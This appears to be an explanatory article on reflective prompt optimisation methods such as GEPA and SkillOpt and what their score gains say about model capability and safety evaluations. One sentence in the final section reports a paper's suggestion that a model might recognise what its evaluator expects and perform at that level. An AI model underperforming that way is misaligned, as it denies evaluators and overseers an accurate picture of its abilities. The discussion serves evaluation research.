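# Reflective Prompt Optimisation and Capability Elicitation

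## Prompts, agents and capability elicitation

Reflective prompt optimisation is a way of improving an AI agent by rewriting its instructions. A language model reads records of the agent's attempts at some tasks, diagnoses what went wrong and writes new instructions, and a program keeps the versions that score better. The weights of the agent's own model, the billions of numbers set during training, stay fixed. The best-known method of this kind is GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues introduced in *GEPA* (2025).

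Rewriting an agent's instructions often raises its score by a large margin, but it is harder to determine what the increase means. This question matters outside engineering because governments and AI companies test models for dangerous capabilities, and the results of those tests also depend on the instructions.

### An agent and its instructions

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation. In most applications, a developer writes a fixed part of the prompt, called the system prompt, which comes before every task and sets out the model's role, the rules and the format of the answer. An agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and lets it use tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, between calls.

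Agrawal and colleagues worked with an agent that answers questions by searching documents. If a user asks for the population of the island group to which a small parish belongs, the agent first searches with the question as written, finds a page about the parish and summarises it. The model then uses the question and summary to write a second search query, and answers after that search. The instruction for the second query began as a single line: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." It didn't explain what the second search was for. GEPA's replacement fills most of a page. It explains that the first search tends to cover only one of the things the question depends on, warns against paraphrasing the question, and works through the parish example, giving "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" as a good query.

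The model inside the agent is the target model, and the model that rewrites the instructions is the reflection model. One model can fill both roles. The original one-line instruction is the seed prompt, and every version the search produces is a candidate. A rollout is one complete attempt at one task, including scoring. It produces a trace, which is the written record of the model's reasoning, its queries, the documents retrieved and any error messages. At the end of the rollout, a scorer compares the answer with a stored correct one and returns a number. During the search, the scorer also returns a written explanation, such as which document the agent failed to find. A scorer that does this is called a feedback function.

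In Agrawal and colleagues' notation, the agent is a function Φ with prompts Π and weights Θ, and the metric μ gives each output a value between 0 and 1. The score of a set of prompts is the expected value of μ(Φ(x; Π, Θ), m) over the tasks, where x is the question and m is the information used for scoring, usually the right answer. Reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, raises this score by changing Θ. GEPA keeps Θ fixed and searches for a better Π within a fixed budget of rollouts, since each rollout takes time and money.

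### Capability and measured score

The formula includes both Π and Θ, so a score depends on both the prompt and the model. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with PaLM 2-L, a Google model of that year, on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The experiment varied only the sentence that opened the model's answer.

| Opening sentence | Test problems solved (%) |
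|---|---|
| (none) | 34.0 |
| Let's work together to solve this problem step by step. | 49.4 |
| Let's solve the problem together. | 60.5 |
| Let's think step by step. | 71.8 |
| Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2 |

The 49.4 is surprising because its prompt combines two sentences that each score higher alone. The version of PaLM 2-L in this experiment had not been trained to follow instructions, which probably exaggerates the spread. For text-bison, which had been, the reported scores ranged only from 56.8 with no instruction to 68.5 with the best one.

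Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity is expressed on one occasion under particular constraints. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to language models and compares them with a child who fails a psychological test because she misunderstands the wording of the question. A model that cannot answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to the wrong one. Equally, passing one test does not establish that a model has an ability.

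*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability in a way that can be computed. A model has a capability if its average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. A capability is latent if prompting or steering (intervening in the model's internal activity) can bring it out, and absent if only further training can create it. However, an average can be far below a model's best result. Over the five openings in the table above, PaLM 2-L averages about 59 percent, while its best is 80. Someone who wants a dependable product should care about the average, but a safety evaluator needs something closer to the maximum, because a determined user can keep trying prompts.

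### Elicitation and under-elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do on a task. Under-elicitation means falling short of that, so that the measured score understates the model's ability. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs elicitation experiments as part of testing models for dangerous abilities. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers several techniques, including prompting, giving the model tools, picking the best of many answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) would.

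Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can solve half of a set of hacking tasks. An evaluator runs the model with a plain prompt, finds that it solves 20 percent, and reports that it falls below the threshold. If another prompt would have raised the score to 60 percent, the report is wrong, and the developer releases the model without the safeguards. Users then receive the same weights and have months to find the better prompt. The evaluator correctly measured the model's performance with one prompt but wrongly treated the result as the limit of what the model could do.

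This is why *Frontier Lag* (2026) treats a capability claim that omits the elicitation method as a claim about a testing configuration only. It also cites work by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in which differences in elicitation mattered much more than differences between model versions on certain agent tasks. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) list what an evaluation must specify to be interpretable, including the prompting technique, the tools, the settings and the limit on queries or tokens. Even when all of this is recorded, a low score does not prove inability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot in general rule out a given harmful capability.

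### Training, validation and held-out tests

Trying harder to raise a score creates the opposite risk, that the score overstates the model's ability. The standard protection, which Agrawal and colleagues also use, is to divide the tasks into three groups. On the training tasks, the reflection model can read the questions, correct answers and traces, and it writes new instructions from them. On the validation tasks, the optimiser sees only the scores, which it uses to choose between candidate prompts. The experimenter runs the held-out test at the end, on tasks that played no part in writing or choosing the prompt.

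The winning prompt's validation score is usually too high, because choosing the best of many candidates on a small set of tasks favours prompts that scored well by chance. Scoring the prompt on new test tasks removes that bias and shows whether the prompt merely contains answers to particular training questions. But the test tasks normally come from the same benchmark as the training tasks, so any peculiarity shared across the benchmark will be present in the training, validation and test sets.

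### Three explanations of a gain

GEPA raised the score of Agrawal and colleagues' document-search agent from 38 to 69 out of 100 on held-out questions. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, whose weights did not change. The new instructions may have drawn out a capability the model already had, supplied knowledge it lacked, or fitted a quirk of the test, the judge or the model.

The GSM8K table gives the simplest case of a latent capability. The advice to take a deep breath contains no arithmetic and no facts about the problems, so PaLM 2-L's ability to solve the additional problems was already in its weights.

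An optimised prompt can supply knowledge that the model lacks. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a model that grades whether a support agent collected the right address details from a customer who needs a new card. GEPA expanded the grader's prompt from about 12 lines to about 80, and accuracy on held-out conversations rose. The added lines list which parts of an address count, exclude "address type", instruct the grader to ignore messages from human staff, and cover customers who have only a virtual card. Even a more capable model could not have guessed these company-specific rules, some of which came from explanations that human annotators had written for earlier cases.

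A case from Agrawal and colleagues is harder to interpret. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write low-level programs for a specialised AMD chip, and their feedback function looked up passages in technical manuals that matched the compiler's error messages. One prompt from this search raised the average use of the chip's vector units from 4.25 to 26.85 percent. The manuals surely helped, but an agent that could retrieve manual passages directly, without GEPA, reached only 16.33 percent, so access to the text cannot explain the whole gain. The search also ran on the same programs it was meant to improve, so the prompt may be tuned to them. All three explanations may account for part of the gain.

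Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, found an optimised prompt that had fitted a quirk of its dataset. They used Web of Lies, a set of puzzles about who is lying, in which the correct answer is occasionally "unknown". The target model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered "unknown" too often. In one training batch it gave that answer for every character, and a second model, acting as judge, wrongly concluded that all three characters in a puzzle were telling the truth, when one was indeterminate. The optimiser turned this error into a general rule that the puzzles always have definite answers. The rule is false, but it raised the score, and when the researchers tested the prompt section by section, this was the part that made a difference. The 120 held-out puzzles did not expose the problem because "unknown"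 is rare among them too. The same prompt would presumably do badly on a set where half the answers were "unknown".

Some effective prompts depend on the quirks of a particular model. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023) reached 83.9 percent on GSM8K with PaLM 2-L, using a prompt that was little more than the word "SOLUTION". The model already had the arithmetic ability, but the prompt elicited it because of how PaLM 2-L happens to continue text, so there is little reason to expect the same wording to work on another model.

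Melcer and colleagues also replaced the correct answers in the training tasks with wrong ones and optimised prompts as before, on science questions, Web of Lies and multi-step arithmetic. Test accuracy did not fall significantly on any of them. They think the prompts helped mainly by giving instructions about format and general advice, such as reasoning step by step, and rarely through the content of any one question. With 30 runs in each main condition, they would probably have detected a large loss but missed a small one, and they tested only one model. The result makes it unlikely that gains on general reasoning tasks come from knowledge supplied in the prompt. It doesn't apply to the card company, whose rules a model can get only from someone who knows them.

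The three explanations have different consequences for a safety evaluator. If the prompt elicited a latent capability, the earlier, lower score underestimated what the model could do. If the prompt supplied knowledge, the estimate of risk should rise only for people who could supply that knowledge themselves, which is one reason AISI relates its elicitation experiments to the skills and resources of different malicious actors. If the gain came from a quirk of the test, the estimate should not change.

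### From APE to GEPA

Automatic prompt optimisation of this kind goes back to *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE). APE gave a language model a few example inputs and outputs, had it propose instructions that would produce those outputs from the inputs, scored each proposal and kept the best. Its instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks of one collection. Further rounds of rewording added little, perhaps because the model had no information about the errors the earlier instructions had led to.

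Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) added diagnosis in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, where a model criticises the current prompt based on its errors and then edits the prompt to address the criticism. They called the criticism a "gradient", after the quantity used in numerical training to determine how to adjust the weights. Three methods followed in September 2023. Yang and colleagues' OPRO gave the model a list of past prompts with their scores and asked for a better one. Promptbreeder evolved a population of prompts along with the instructions for mutating them. Guo, Wang and colleagues' *EvoPrompt* used the language model to carry out the crossover and mutation steps of a standard evolutionary algorithm, combining two parent prompts and altering the result.

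These methods mostly dealt with a single prompt, but an agent may have several. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) passed written criticism back through all the components of a system. Melcer and colleagues' results with wrong answers are evidence against taking the gradient analogy literally, since a numerical learner trained on wrong answers would learn them. *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIPRO, which tunes instructions and worked examples together across every step of a program, using a statistical model to predict which combinations will score well. A later version, MIPROv2, was the main rival prompt optimiser in the GEPA experiments.

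GEPA appeared in July 2025 and was selected for an oral presentation at ICLR 2026. It combined written diagnosis with evolutionary search and gave the reflection model the full trace of each attempt. Later methods have kept this approach. SkillOpt, which *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) compares with GEPA, makes a limited number of edits at a time to a skills document and keeps a record of rejected edits.

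## How reflective search rewrites instructions

A reflective optimiser looks for better wording among an unlimited number of possible texts, and it can find out whether a text works only by running the agent. Agrawal and colleagues express the problem in one formula:

best Π = arg max over Π of E₍ₓ,ₘ₎∼T [ μ(Φ(x; Π, Θ), m) ], subject to number of rollouts ≤ B

The goal is to find the set of prompts Π that gives the agent Φ the highest expected score on tasks drawn from T, while running the agent at most B times.

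T stands for all the tasks the agent might meet, so nobody can compute the expectation. GEPA instead averages over a validation set, which held between 45 and 300 tasks in the original experiments. B ranged from about 1,800 to 7,100 rollouts when the target model was Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba.

### One pass through the loop

The document-search agent described earlier comes from experiments on HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions whose answers depend on more than one Wikipedia article. The agent calls the language model in four steps: summarising the first documents, writing a second search query, summarising the new documents and answering the question. Each of these steps is a module with its own prompt. GEPA improves the four prompts as follows.

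1. It divides the data into 150 training tasks and 300 validation tasks, runs the seed prompts on all 300 validation tasks and records the score on each.
2. It picks a parent from the pool of candidates. At first the pool contains only the seed.
3. It runs the parent on a minibatch of three random training tasks and saves the traces, scores and feedback. If all three answers are right, the default setting skips the rewrite, since there is no error to diagnose.
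4. It takes the next module in rotation. The reflection model reads that module's prompt and the saved material, and writes a new prompt. The other three prompts stay as they were, and the result is the child.
5. It runs the child on the same three tasks and discards it unless it scores higher than the parent.
6. A child that passes joins the pool, and GEPA runs it on all 300 validation tasks and records each score.
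7. It returns to step 2 until the budget runs out, then outputs the candidate with the highest average on the validation set.

Checking a candidate takes far more rollouts than writing one. A rejected child uses six rollouts, three for its parent and three for itself, while an accepted child uses 306. The HotpotQA run on Qwen3 8B had a budget of 6,871 rollouts, so GEPA could accept at most 21 new candidates.

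The test in step 5 takes little compute but is unreliable. If the parent and the child each have an even chance of solving any task, the child will still get a higher total on three tasks about 34 percent of the time. The rate is probably lower in practice, because a model solves some tasks every time and others never, but a useless rewrite can still easily pass. The validation run doesn't remove that rewrite from the pool. It only determines whether GEPA is likely to build on it later and whether it can be selected at the end.

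### What the reflection model reads and writes

The reflection model receives the current prompt, the traces, the feedback and a short standing instruction. It must first identify the input format and describe the task in detail, based on the examples. Then it must look for "niche and domain specific factual information about the task" and put all of it into the new prompt, since the target model may not have access to it later. If the target model's answers show a strategy that would work on other tasks, the new prompt should include that as well.

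The request for facts means that the method adds knowledge to the prompt, which is one of the three explanations of a gain. The added facts can be very specific. The GEPA repository contains a prompt for the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Some of its advice is general, such as checking that every digit is valid in the given base. Other lines are notes on individual problems, including the full solution and answer (41/800) to one about 100 ordered numbers. Agrawal and colleagues took their AIME training tasks from the 2022–2024 papers and tested on the 2025 paper, so notes like these could not reveal a test answer and could help only with similar problems.

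Facts in the prompt can come from the reflection model's own knowledge as well as from the training tasks. In the original experiments, the target model also served as the reflection model, so the new prompts drew on the target's own knowledge and on the data. The repository's introductory example uses GPT-4.1 Mini as the target and GPT-5, a stronger OpenAI model, as the reflection model. If GPT-5 adds a theorem to the prompt that GPT-4.1 Mini doesn't know, part of the gain comes from GPT-5's knowledge.

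### The feedback function

The usual metric for HotpotQA scores each answer 1 or 0. A 0 could mean that the second query was bad, or that the query was good but the agent misread the document it found. GEPA's feedback function, μ_f, supplements the score with text that helps distinguish these cases.

For HotpotQA, the text lists the relevant documents that the agent has not yet retrieved at each stage. For IFBench, a benchmark of instructions with precise constraints such as using a word at least three times, it lists the constraints that the answer met and those it broke. PUPA tests whether an agent can get help from an outside model without revealing a user's personal details, and its text only splits the total score into one for quality and one for leakage. For coding tasks, the text can include compiler errors and speed measurements, which an ordinary scorer would reduce to a single number.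 Developers can also add explanations written by human graders, as the card company in the previous section did.

Feedback about each stage is useful because GEPA rewrites the modules in rotation, and the module whose turn it is may have done its job well. A final score of 0 alone would not show whether that module was at fault, so the reflection model might change a prompt that was working.

The feedback can also contain information that the agent will never have in use, such as the list of missing HotpotQA documents, which comes from the answer key. If the agent found the article on the parish but missed the one on the archipelago, the reflection model can use that list to write a rule about looking for the wider region. This is presumably how the Madeira example got into the prompt.

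### A prompt before and after

With GPT-4.1 Mini as the target model, GEPA replaced the one-line query prompt with one that has six parts, each with its own heading. The table gives short excerpts from the full text in the repository.

| Part of the prompt | Excerpt or content | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| Seed (complete) | "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." | Names of the inputs and output |
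| Input | summary_1 comes from a document found in the first search and answers part of the question | How the agent works |
| Purpose | "Your generated query aims to find the *missing pieces* of information" | How the agent works |
| Observations | "First-hop documents often cover one entity or aspect" | A pattern in the data |
| Observations | From a parish to its region; from a song to its album | Cases from training |
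| Building the query | Name the broader or related entity, and keep the key context of the question | Procedure |
| Strategy | "What entity or aspect does this summary hint at" that could answer the question? | Procedure |
| Output | "Do not include the original question or simply rephrase it." | Format and a common error |

GPT-4.1 Mini could surely have written a query about the population of Madeira if asked. But the seed prompt gave no indication that a search with the original question had already taken place, or that the model's query should find what that search had missed. The lines about how the agent works supply this information, which is more a description of the model's task than new knowledge of the world. Any developer who knew the program could have written them.

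The observation that the missing document tends to concern something broader describes HotpotQA's questions in particular, and it could mislead an agent whose users mostly ask about details of a broad subject. The score measures the prompt as a whole, so we can't tell from its rise which of these lines helped.

### Choosing a parent by Pareto selection

The simplest way to pick a parent in step 2 would be to take the candidate with the highest average. GEPA looks at each validation task separately instead. Suppose the pool has three candidates and there are four tasks:

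| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |

GEPA first finds the candidates with the best score on each task: A and C on task 1, B and C on task 2, B on task 3, and C on task 4. It then removes any candidate that another one dominates, meaning that the other scores at least as high on every task and higher on at least one. C dominates A because it matches A on task 1 and does better on tasks 2 and 4. C does not dominate B because B solves task 3 and C does not.

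B and C form the Pareto frontier. B is best on two tasks and C on three, so GEPA picks B with probability 2/5 and C with probability 3/5. A greedy search would pick C every time.

Some wording in B evidently helps with task 3, and a search that extended only C would have to rediscover it. Agrawal and colleagues show a greedy run that found one improvement early, then used the rest of its budget without improving on it. In their comparison on four benchmarks, Pareto selection produced better prompts than a greedy search or a search that kept the top four candidates.

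Under this rule, if no candidate can solve a task, they all tie for best on it with a score of 0, and each gets credit. Adding a fifth task of this kind would change the probabilities to 3/7 for B and 4/7 for C. A validation set full of such tasks therefore pushes the surviving candidates towards equal chances of being chosen. Each entry in the table also comes from a single rollout, and the same model may answer differently next time, so B could owe its place to one lucky answer on task 3.

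The frontier guides only the search. When the search ends, GEPA returns the single candidate with the best average, which here would be C. Whatever B does better is lost unless a descendant has combined it with C's strengths. Developers can also turn off frontier-based selection. The current GEPA library includes an option that always extends the best candidate and another, called epsilon-greedy, that usually does so but sometimes picks at random.

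### Merging two lines of descent

Rewriting is slow at combining strengths because it changes one module at a time. GEPA can therefore also make a candidate by merging two existing ones. For example, one line of descent from the seed may have improved the HotpotQA agent's query prompt, while another improved its answer prompt. The merge step takes the query prompt from the first and the answer prompt from the second, and keeps the seed's versions of the two summary prompts. If both lines have changed the same module, the merge step uses the version from the candidate with the higher score and breaks ties at random. It copies existing text, so it does not need the reflection model.

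Two candidates can be merged only if they have a common ancestor, neither descends from the other, and neither scores below that ancestor. There must also be at least one module that only one of them has changed. An agent with a single prompt cannot meet this last condition, so its candidates cannot be merged.

A merged candidate still has to pass the minibatch test, and the original experiments allowed at most five merges in a run. The two prompts may not fit together, for example if the new answer prompt relies on summaries in a form that only its own line of descent produced. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, merging raised the average result with GPT-4.1 Mini and lowered it with Qwen3 8B. They attribute the drop to the timing of the merges, since they used the same settings for both models and merging should help most once the lines have diverged. Merging is on by default in the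 version of GEPA in DSPy, a framework for building programs out of language-model calls, and off by default in the separate GEPA library.

### How MIPROv2, TextGrad and SkillOpt differ

The main alternatives to GEPA also use a language model to write instructions. They differ in when the model writes them, how many versions they keep, and the criteria for keeping a new one.

| Method | What it changes | When it writes new text | What it keeps |
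|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | One module's prompt at a time | Throughout, from traces and feedback | Every child that beats its parent on three tasks |
| MIPROv2 | Instructions and worked examples for all modules | Before the search | The best combination of existing pieces |
| TextGrad | Prompts or other text in a system | Throughout, from criticism passed back step by step | One current version |
| SkillOpt | A few passages of a skill document | Throughout, from batches of successes and failures | One current version, changed only on strict improvement |

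Before it starts searching, MIPROv2 runs the agent on training tasks. When the final answer scores well, it saves each module's input and output as a worked example. A language model then writes several instructions for each module, using summaries of the data and the program. Agrawal and colleagues had MIPROv2 prepare 18 instructions and 18 sets of examples. If each of the HotpotQA agent's four modules can use any instruction with any set of examples, there are about 11 billion combinations. MIPROv2 scores some of these on small batches of tasks and uses a statistical model of the results to choose which others to try.

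Opsahl-Ong and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of this design, which is that the results cannot improve the proposals. If none of the 18 instructions for the second query mentions that a first search has taken place, the optimiser cannot add it. Worked examples, however, can show a model things that are hard to put into words. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues found in 2024 that examples were often essential to the largest gains, and that instructions mattered more for tasks with conditional rules. A year later, Agrawal and colleagues got better results from instructions alone, which they attribute partly to newer models being better at following detailed instructions and analysing their own errors.

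TextGrad also learns from errors but divides the diagnosis into steps. In the simplest case, a prompt leads to an answer and the answer to an evaluation. One call to a language model criticises the answer, a second uses that criticism to explain how the prompt should change, and a third rewrites the prompt. In a larger system, the criticism passes back through every connection, adding up to one call for each. GEPA's reflection model instead reads the whole trace at once and must infer where the problem began.

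In their experiments on prompts, Yuksekgonul and colleagues used batches of three tasks for 12 iterations and adopted a new prompt only if it scored higher on the validation set than the previous one. A prompt for counting objects started as advice to think step by step. The final version had instructions to list each item with its quantity, add up the quantities and check the total. Like the greedy search in the example above, this procedure keeps only one current prompt, so it cannot go back to a prompt like B that was worse on average but better at one kind of task.

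### SkillOpt's small edits

A skill is a document of procedures that an agent reads before it starts work. *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) treats editing such a document like training a neural network, where each step changes the weights only slightly. In each step of SkillOpt, the target model attempts 40 training tasks. The reflection model reads the failures and the successes in separate groups of eight, so that it can correct errors without removing advice that works. It proposes edits that each add, delete or replace a passage, then merges and ranks them and keeps at most four. This limit, which Yang and colleagues call a textual learning rate, falls to two as the run goes on.

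The program then runs the edited document on the validation set and accepts it only if the score is strictly higher than before. It records each rejected edit with the loss it caused, and the reflection model reads this record in later steps to avoid proposing the same edits again. After each full pass through the training data, the program runs the same 20 tasks with the old and the new document and sorts them by whether they improved, got worse, stayed right or stayed wrong. The reflection model uses this comparison to write longer-term advice in a protected part of the document, and this advice must also pass the validation test.

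The validation test is much harder to pass than GEPA's three-task test. Yang and colleagues' finished documents contained one to four accepted edits and were 300 to 2,000 tokens long (a token is roughly three quarters of a word). A person can easily check a short history of small edits. But SkillOpt cannot accept an edit that temporarily lowers the score on the way to a better document, and it has no other candidates to fall back on.

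The benefit of limiting edits is less clear. When Yang and colleagues removed the limit, the score on a set of mathematics questions fell from 61.3 to 57.3. But in another of their comparisons, the default limit of four edits scored only 56.5 on the same questions, so the four-point fall may just be variation between runs. Removing both the longer-term advice and the reflection model's private notes on which kinds of edits had worked had a much larger effect on spreadsheet tasks, lowering the score from 77.5 to 55.0. The same change lowered scores by less than two points on the other two benchmarks in that comparison.

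### Variants from 2026

GEPA changes an agent's prompts but not its structure, so it cannot help if the answer lies in a document that the agent's two searches cannot reach. *FAPO* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) replaces GEPA's fixed loop with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can also change the program. After each run, one part of the system traces failures to the step where they began and judges whether a better prompt could fix them. Claude Code tries new prompts first. If these stop helping, and the task's rules allow further changes, it adjusts settings such as the number of documents retrieved, or adds steps. A separate reviewer checks every proposal for leaked answers and for changes to the scorer. Claude Code can read individual training cases but sees only average scores on the validation and test sets.

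On HoVer, a benchmark that involves checking claims against several Wikipedia articles, FAPO increased the agent's searches from three to four or five. On IFBench, it added program code that enforces the constraints. These changes account for most of its advantage over GEPA. FAPO led by an average of 14.1 points across 18 comparisons. Its average lead was 33.8 points in the six where it changed the agent's structure and about 4 points in the other twelve. The larger gains are weaker evidence of what the target model can do, because code that makes an answer use a word three times raises the agent's score whether or not the model could have followed the instruction.

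The GEPA library now also accepts any text that a program can score, including code and whole agent designs. Judging whether a higher score reveals an ability of the model therefore requires knowing what the optimiser was allowed to edit as well as which optimiser was used.

Other researchers have restricted what the search may edit. GEPA's reflection model rewrites a module's whole prompt each time, so a safety rule or an output format can disappear if the scorer doesn't check for it. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) divides the prompt into blocks and lets the developer freeze some of them. In a test with rules that prevented a higher score, optimisers without such blocks dropped the rules. Freezing preserves only the wording, and Acharya and colleagues point out that a new line in one block can still change the agent's behaviour by undermining a rule in another. *SPLICE*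 also subtracts a length penalty of λ × max(0, L/L₀ − 1) from a candidate's score, where L is the candidate's length, L₀ the seed's length and λ a weight the developer chooses. If λ were 0.01, a prompt three times as long as the seed would lose two percentage points.

*BONSAI* (2026), from IBM Research, changes how the search rates candidates. It builds a tree of edited skill documents and rates each one partly by its own score and partly by the scores of the versions derived from it. A document may score well because it happens to suit the validation tasks, in which case almost any further edit will make it worse. Including the later versions' scores favours documents that can still improve, but BONSAI returns the document with the highest score of its own.

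*Explore More, Validate Less* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) separates the search for new prompts from their validation. GEPA runs every accepted child prompt on the full validation set before it chooses the next parent, which takes a lot of compute and makes the steps hard to run in parallel. Zhou and Cheng instead first build a pool of 100 prompts using only the training tasks. The program runs up to five randomly chosen parents on 15 questions each. It forms five groups of three from each parent's answers, with at least one error in every group, and writes a new prompt from each group in parallel. A child joins the pool if it beats its parent's saved score on the same three questions.

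They wait until the pool of 100 prompts is complete before running any on the whole validation set, and then they run only 20. They tested two ways to choose the 20. The first takes the seed and 19 others at random. The second starts with five random prompts and trains a small neural network to predict a prompt's score from its text, then picks prompts that have high predicted scores or differ from those already tried.

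This search saves rollouts on validation. Each new prompt still takes about three rollouts for the parent and three for the child, as in GEPA. But with 300 validation tasks, the final stage takes 6,000 rollouts, while validating the whole pool would take 30,000. The search cannot use Pareto selection, because candidates have no validation scores until it ends.

Zhou and Cheng compared their method with GEPA on five benchmarks and two small models. Even with random choices at both stages, their method scored higher than GEPA in eight of the ten cases. Using the neural network to choose beat random choice in only five. This casts some doubt on how much careful selection contributes. But their search also explored a much larger pool of prompts than GEPA's 30 full validations allowed, so the higher scores could come from dropping Pareto selection, trying more prompts, or both.

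## What a higher score can and cannot prove

GEPA and its rivals all return the prompt that scored best on the validation tasks. Part of that prompt's gain over the seed may be luck, so the gain may overstate how much ability the search uncovered. The final score is also only the best that one search found, so it doesn't establish the most the model can do.

### A lower bound but no upper bound

Suppose an agent with an optimised prompt solves 200 of 300 held-out tasks. The standard error of that score is √(0.667 × 0.333 / 300), or 2.7 points, so the experimenter can be about 95 percent confident that the agent would solve at least 62 percent of tasks of this kind. That figure is a lower bound on what the model can do with that prompt, those tools and that scorer. The bound holds regardless of how the optimiser found the prompt, provided the search did not use the 300 tasks.

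If the model had solved only 20 percent of the tasks with the best prompt found, the experimenter would have learned much less. One successful prompt is enough to prove that a model can solve these tasks, but proving that it can't would require ruling out every possible prompt, and a search tries perhaps a few dozen.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited the best a model can do. It cites a cybersecurity benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of buffer overflows (a common type of memory bug), and attributes the low score to under-elicitation. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) raises the possibility that a model can recognise what its evaluator expects and perform at that level, in which case more effort at elicitation may not help.

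A failed search is still some evidence that the model lacks an ability. If an optimiser finds the ability nine times out of ten when the model has it, a failure cuts the odds that the model has it tenfold. But nobody knows this success rate for an ability that no one has yet elicited. This uncertainty matters more for an AI system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no tester found, than for misuse, where the evaluator need only consider what people could elicit.

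### Headroom

*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* gives a name to the room that an optimiser has to work in. The headroom is

H = s_max − s_base

where s_base is the score under the seed prompt and s_max is the best score that any text could produce with the same weights, settings and scoring. An optimiser's true gain cannot exceed H.

Nobody can observe s_max, because it is the maximum over all possible texts and an experiment tries only some of them. A better prompt therefore gives only a lower bound on H, the headroom. On GSM8K, PaLM 2-L scored 34.0 with no opening sentence and 80.2 with the advice to take a deep breath, so H was at least 46.2 points. In the same month, Promptbreeder reached 83.9 with the same model, which raised the lower bound to 49.9 and showed that 80.2 was not s_max.

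Some results suggest that little headroom remains, such as a high seed score, careful hand-written prompts that do no better, or validation gains that disappear on the test set. But even if much headroom remained, an unimaginative prompt writer would produce the second result and a weak optimiser would produce the third.

A large H does not imply that the model has much latent capability either. The definition allows a prompt to contain any text, so the best prompt might include a textbook chapter or a company's rulebook. For a fixed list of test questions, it might contain the answers. Headroom also includes points that a model loses by putting a correct answer in a form the scorer rejects, or by failing to finish before a time limit.

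### How luck produces a gain

An optimiser that scores k candidates on the same n validation tasks can report a gain even if every candidate has the same true performance as the seed.

1. On each task, subtract the seed's score from the candidate's. Call the standard deviation of these differences σ.
2. The candidate's measured gain is the average of the n differences. The true gain is zero, but the measured one will typically miss it by about one standard error, σ/√n.
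3. If these errors follow a bell curve, the chance that one candidate's gain exceeds t standard errors is very roughly e^(−t²/2). Among k candidates, about k · e^(−t²/2) will exceed it.
4. The luckiest candidate should lie near the point where that number falls to one. Solving k · e^(−t²/2) = 1 gives t = √(2 ln k).

The apparent gain of the best candidate is therefore about

(σ/√n) · √(2 ln k)

This is the selection noise. It grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks slowly with the number of tasks. Going from 9 to 81 candidates raises it by only about 40 percent, and halving it takes four times as many tasks.

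The study that defines headroom applied this formula to a GEPA run on HotpotQA, with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash as the target. GEPA scored nine candidates on 100 validation tasks, and σ was 0.181. The standard error was 1.81 points and √(2 ln 9) is 2.10, so the expected gain from luck alone was about 3.8 points. The prompt GEPA chose had gained 1.3 points. On 500 held-out tasks, it scored 0.8 points below the seed, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

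The formula √(2 ln k) overestimates the multiplier when k, the number of candidates, is small. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives the exact multiplier for four candidates as 1.03, while the formula gives 1.67. For nine candidates, the exact value is about 1.49. The table uses σ = 0.181 and nine candidates throughout.

| Validation tasks | Standard error (points) | Selection noise, formula | Selection noise, exact multiplier |
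|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 400 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

With 25 tasks the noise is twice as large as with 100, and a prompt no better than the seed could easily score five points higher. A simulation gave results consistent with the last column. The researchers took the actual task-by-task differences, centred them on zero, flipped their signs at random and kept the best of nine simulated candidates, repeating this 20,000 times. The median gain was 2.6 points, and one run in twenty exceeded 4.6, so the best of nine useless prompts would have beaten GEPA's 1.3-point gain more than half the time.

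Even without any selection, 100 tasks are too few to detect a gain of 1.3 points. With the same σ, a single candidate would need to be scored on about 775 tasks for that gain to equal two standard errors.

### What the formula leaves out

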